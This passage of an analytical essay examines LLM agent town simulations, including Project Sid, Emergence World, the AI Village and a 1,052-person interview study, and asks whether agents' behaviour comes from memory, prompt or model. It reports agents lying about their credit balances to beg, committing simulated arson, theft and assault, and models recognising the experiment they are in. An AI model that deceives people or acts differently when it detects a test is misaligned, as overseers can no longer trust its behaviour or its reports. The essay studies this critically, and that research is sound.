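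The uncertainty matters more when someone has to predict what an agent will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and use its past behaviour to derive bounds on how it will behave in new settings. Even a complete record of an agent's actions may be consistent with several predictions. Isabella's behaviour over two days in Smallville fits both a desire for a party and a desire to please whoever she is talking to. An experimenter could test which desire she has by having a friend ask her to cancel the party.

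## What decides behaviour in simulated towns: the memory, the prompt or the model

If a friend asked Isabella to cancel her party and she agreed, her agreement could come from her memories, from instructions that the scaffold adds to every prompt, or from habits the model acquired in training. If every agent running on that model would have agreed, whatever its memories contained, we would learn something about the model but very little about what Isabella wanted. Likewise, the residents of a peaceful town might remember being treated well, have prompts that forbid violence, or run on a model that seldom chooses violence in any setting.

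### Farmers, guards and taxpayers

*Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes groups of between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. In one experiment, 30 agents with the same personality and the same community goal, to build an efficient village, spent 20 minutes together. Every 5 to 10 seconds each agent wrote itself a subgoal, such as farming to secure the food supply, and GPT-4o later inferred the agents' roles from these subgoals. The agents divided into farmers, miners, guards and other roles, and mostly kept them. Their actions also matched their roles. For example, guards crafted fences and artists picked flowers. When the researchers removed the module that tracks what other agents are doing, the roles became very similar and no longer lasted.

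So the agents seem to have specialised because their prompts described what others were doing, but it is less clear that they had lasting aims of their own. The prompt for choosing a subgoal, printed in an appendix, includes an instruction to keep the current subgoal until the agent has accomplished it. If the agents without the module also received that instruction, it can't fully explain the farmers' persistence, but some of that persistence came from the designers. When the researchers changed the community goal to a military society, scouts and strategists appeared, and an artistic village produced curators and collectors. A model asked to plan a military society would probably suggest scouts even outside the simulation.

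An experiment with taxes gives better evidence that text steered these agents. The law required 25 agents to deposit 20% of their inventories in a community chest, while three others campaigned for higher or lower taxes. The campaigners changed what the agents said about taxes, but the agents kept paying about 20%. Halfway through, the agents voted on amendments. In one run the rate fell to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. When the researchers left the law unchanged despite complaints, payments stayed the same. A good test of stored text makes a small change to its meaning and checks whether behaviour changes to match. This experiment comes close, because payments changed to match the new rate in the law. It shows that the agents followed the law, but not that they agreed with it.

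*Project Sid* also reports the spread of a religion, but on much weaker grounds. Twenty agents were priests of the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody religion whose followers call themselves Pastafarians. Any agent that used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a convert and could not lose that status. Even an agent that asked a priest to stop talking about the Spaghetti Monster would have counted. The number of converts grew for two hours, which shows that the words spread but not that any agent believed in the religion.

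Minecraft agents have become far more capable since then. Altera's agents lacked vision and had trouble building anything, but *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a team that finished the game.

### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) changed the model and kept nearly everything else the same. They work for Emergence AI, a startup, and are reporting on its own platform. Each of the five towns began with ten agents, with the same set of names, roles, tools and starting resources. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four. The runs were planned to last 15 days. Crimes in the table are punches, thefts and arson.

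| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes per 100 actions | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4 | 12 |

The mixed town's rate is an estimate based on its 237 crimes and the number of actions implied by the published rates. Rates make a fairer comparison than totals because the Grok town lasted only four days, and the Gemini town ran for 11 days longer. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* reports 183 crimes in the Grok town.

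The towns diverged before the agents had much to remember. On the first date in the logs, a classifier flagged 51 actions as violations in the Grok town, 14 in the Gemini town and none in the Claude town. The classifier over-counts because it includes attempts and mentions of earlier crimes, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. All the agents had started with empty memories, so the model is the most likely source of the early difference.

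The prompt encouraged some of the violence. Agents had a need for "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, though it also labelled physical violence as criminal. One agent, the conflict mediator, had the role of manufacturing "productive conflict". Claude's agents received the same instructions and hit nobody, so the prompt alone was not enough to cause violence. The Grok town might have been peaceful without the sentence about influence, but the study didn't test this.

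Claude's agents didn't follow every instruction either. The prompt warned against voting for everything, yet they cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour. They were agreeable, like Smallville's residents, and here too the model's habits seem to have outweighed the instruction. Ten yes votes in this town are therefore weak evidence that ten agents each judged the proposal separately.

Even the comparison between models is slightly confounded, because each agent's prompt named the model that powered it. If the training text contains jokes about how unruly Grok is, an agent told it is Grok may act unruly to match. The designers could avoid this by leaving the name out.

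Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and published one representative run per town. They report that the general outcome was consistent across runs but the figures varied. They chose cheaper models instead of each company's best, and they present the results as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models.

### A beggar with fifteen credits

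Agents in these towns needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. In a typical deception, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would soon shut down, though the ledger showed that it had some. The totals overstate how common this was, because a claim made to five neighbours counted five times. The 29 claims first flagged in the Claude town came from about six episodes.

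Akkil and colleagues call these claims deliberate, but an agent lies only if it believes that what it says is false. The agents' prompts did contain their true balances. One agent in the Grok town, Mira, had about 15 credits when it announced that its energy was at 0% and begged for one more credit, and it never recharged. An agent that believed it had 15 credits and wanted to survive would have spent some to recharge. Mira may not have used the balance in its prompt, or the model may have written what a desperate character would say. Calling Mira a liar would be more plausible if it had collected the money and then recharged.

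The ten GPT-5-mini agents had a warning in their prompts, in capital letters, that they would die without energy, and all ten died. Here too, the outcome alone doesn't show whether they didn't try to survive or couldn't work out how.

### How Kade came to steal

Two Gemini agents, Flora and another Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the mixed town. Flora set fire to many buildings, including the home of Kade, a Claude agent. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. In the Claude town, the Kade with the same model and role had committed no crimes. Akkil and colleagues call this change "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it.

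The numbers alone would not support that. Kade committed three offences in 4,122 actions. At the same rate, it would have committed about 1.3 in its 1,826 actions in the Claude town, and it would have committed none about a quarter of the time by chance. The details are better evidence, because Kade listed the fires in its threat and its victim, Flora, was the agent that had set them. A memory of the fires would explain both details, but the prompt's general instructions would not explain why Kade chose Flora.

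The mixed town also gives some reason to doubt that the model alone decides behaviour. Akkil and colleagues conclude that how much crime an agent commits depends on its model and not its role. But among the three Gemini agents, Flora committed 7.8 crimes per 100 actions, Mira 3.1 and Anchor 0.6, even though Anchor's role as conflict mediator called for physical confrontations. Something other than the model must explain the thirteenfold difference between Flora and Anchor, such as their roles, their experiences or luck.

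Another of the paper's comparisons is doubtful for the same reason. The Grok agents' crime rate was 4.6% in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one, and Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the influence of peaceful neighbours. But the first figure covers all ten roles and the second only three. A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns.

The clearest effect of a stored record occurred in the mixed town, where residents proposed creating a new resident named Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors still spent several days preparing for the arrival, with a welcome protocol and a published letter to the newcomer. Their conduct makes sense if they believed Lux was coming. No model could have learned about Lux in training, which is where the Pokémon agent got its idea about tea, so the residents' own records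 are the obvious source of the mistake.

### One model and 1,052 interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested one model with different stored texts on a much larger scale. An AI interviewer talked for about two hours with each of 1,052 Americans. Each person's agent was GPT-4o with that person's interview transcript in its prompt. The agent answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's. Participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always give the same answer.

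score = (agent's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers) = 68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 85%

The agents got about 69% of the answers right, so the 85% score is not their raw accuracy. Agents given only demographic facts, such as age and race, scored 71% on the same measure as the 85%. The model could therefore predict a good deal from general knowledge about kinds of people, and the interview added about 14 percentage points.

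Those 14 points came from the stored text, since the model was the same for everyone. Agents given a bullet-point summary instead of the transcript scored 83%, so the result depended little on the wording, and the agents did well on the paraphrase control. They were less accurate at predicting what people did in economic games, where the comparable score was 66%.

This doesn't establish that the agents believed their answers, which were predictions of what a particular person would say. A pollster who had read the transcript might fill in the survey just as accurately without sharing that person's opinions. The agents also never acted on their answers. An agent that said it distrusted banks never had to choose where to keep its money, so its behaviour couldn't show whether it really distrusted them.

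### The same persona as prose and as a table

Bullet points made little difference to the survey answers, but layout can matter a great deal in other tasks. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompt described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff, and the researchers wrote the description as a paragraph, a list or a table. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, with 30 runs of each kind, while the same change moved another model's rate by 1 point.

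The layout of a prompt contains no information about the other player, so it shouldn't matter to a player who wants points. But both cooperating and defecting can be sensible in a repeated game, depending on what one expects from the other player, so a small change in format might switch a model's strategy without changing its aim. Still, a researcher who had tried only one format might have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cooperative, or that it wasn't, because of how the persona was formatted.

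*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, audits earlier simulations and reports that models could often identify the experiment they were part of. A model that recognises a famous study of conformity may conform because the people in that study did. The paper also reports that many prompts steered the agents towards a particular result. When the team corrected such flaws and reran some well-known experiments, some of the group effects disappeared or reversed.

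People who build simulations can reply that they are exploring what could happen. Ye and colleagues accept this use. They ask for only modest checks when a simulation suggests a hypothesis, stronger checks when it is used to explain why something happened, and the strongest when it is used to advise on policy. By this standard, *Emergence World* is good evidence that towns with the same rules can turn out very differently, but weaker evidence about why the Grok town collapsed.

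### Adding one sentence to every profile

A different reply is to test the causes directly. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, add a single sentence to every agent's profile and compare the outcome Y with that of a matched run without the sentence:

effect = average of σ × (Y_with − Y_without)

Here σ is +1 if the researchers predicted an increase and −1 if they predicted a decrease, so a positive effect is one in the predicted direction. They record their predictions in advance and average over different models and prompt wordings.

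In a simulation of residential segregation, the outcome was the gap between the rates at which white and Black households moved away. A profile sentence about disliking minority status widened the gap most consistently, and one about preferring integration narrowed it most clearly. Across four simulations, 12 of 23 such sentences had an effect in the predicted direction that was clearly distinguishable from zero. So a sentence can shift a group's behaviour in a way that fits its meaning, but nearly half did not clearly do so. Different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality moved the agents' contributions to a common fund in opposite directions, and moving a sentence within the profile could also change its effect.

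Liu and colleagues also check whether the agents behaved as the explanation requires. In a simulation where cooperation was supposed to spread by example, some sentences changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so the agents could not have been copying each other. The same check would help with Kade. If the theft was a response to the fires, the fires should appear in Kade's record before the theft.

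### A year of notes in the AI Village

The AI Village, run by the nonprofit Sage, gives agents from several companies their own computers, a group chat and shared goals such as raising money for charity. It had been running for a year when the Indian science magazine Shaastra reported on it. After each session, an agent adds a summary of it to a text document. Adam Binksmith, who helps run the project, thinks these documents give a glimpse of the agents' "personalities", because each agent tracks different aspects of its day. The agents mostly cooperate, though researchers have also seen frustration and deception.

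Binksmith compares the village to an ecosystem that an anthropologist could visit. Its agents act on the real world for long periods, so it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but it isn't a controlled experiment and can't easily show where that behaviour comes from. Two agents' documents may differ because the agents had different experiences, or because they run on different models that would have written different notes about the same day. Those notes then go back into the prompt, so a model's habits can affect an agent both directly and through its memory. The same is true of Emergence World after its first day.

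### Giving one agent another's memories

To separate these causes, an experimenter has to copy a memory file from one agent to another. Kade's case suggests how:

| Kept the same | Changed | What the experimenter would do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and prompt | Model | Give Kade's file from the tenth day in the mixed town to Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini as well as Claude |
| Model and prompt | Memory | Give that file to the Kade of the peaceful Claude town, where Flora has burned nothing |
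| Model and facts | Prompt | Record the fires as a table instead of sentences, or remove the line about gaining influence by punching |

Researchers have run parts of this experiment. Menon and colleagues gave several models the same transcript of a drifting agent, and only some of them returned to the assigned goal. The interview study gave one model many people's stories. Ye and colleagues kept a persona's content and changed its layout. No experiment of this kind has varied the model, the memory and the prompt with the same agents in the same town. That matters because the causes can combine. A memory of arson might lead Claude to steal but not GPT-5-mini, and then neither the memory nor the model alone would explain the theft.

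The second row of the table would be the most informative about belief. If Kade, with the transplanted memories, stole from an innocent Flora and left everyone else alone, the surroundings couldn't be the reason. Kade would seem to be acting on a false belief that Flora had burned down its home, especially if it also stole from her when the memory was worded differently. A different model might act differently on the same belief, much as two people with the same grievance can because of their temperaments. For example, a Gemini agent with the same file might set fire to Flora's home instead.
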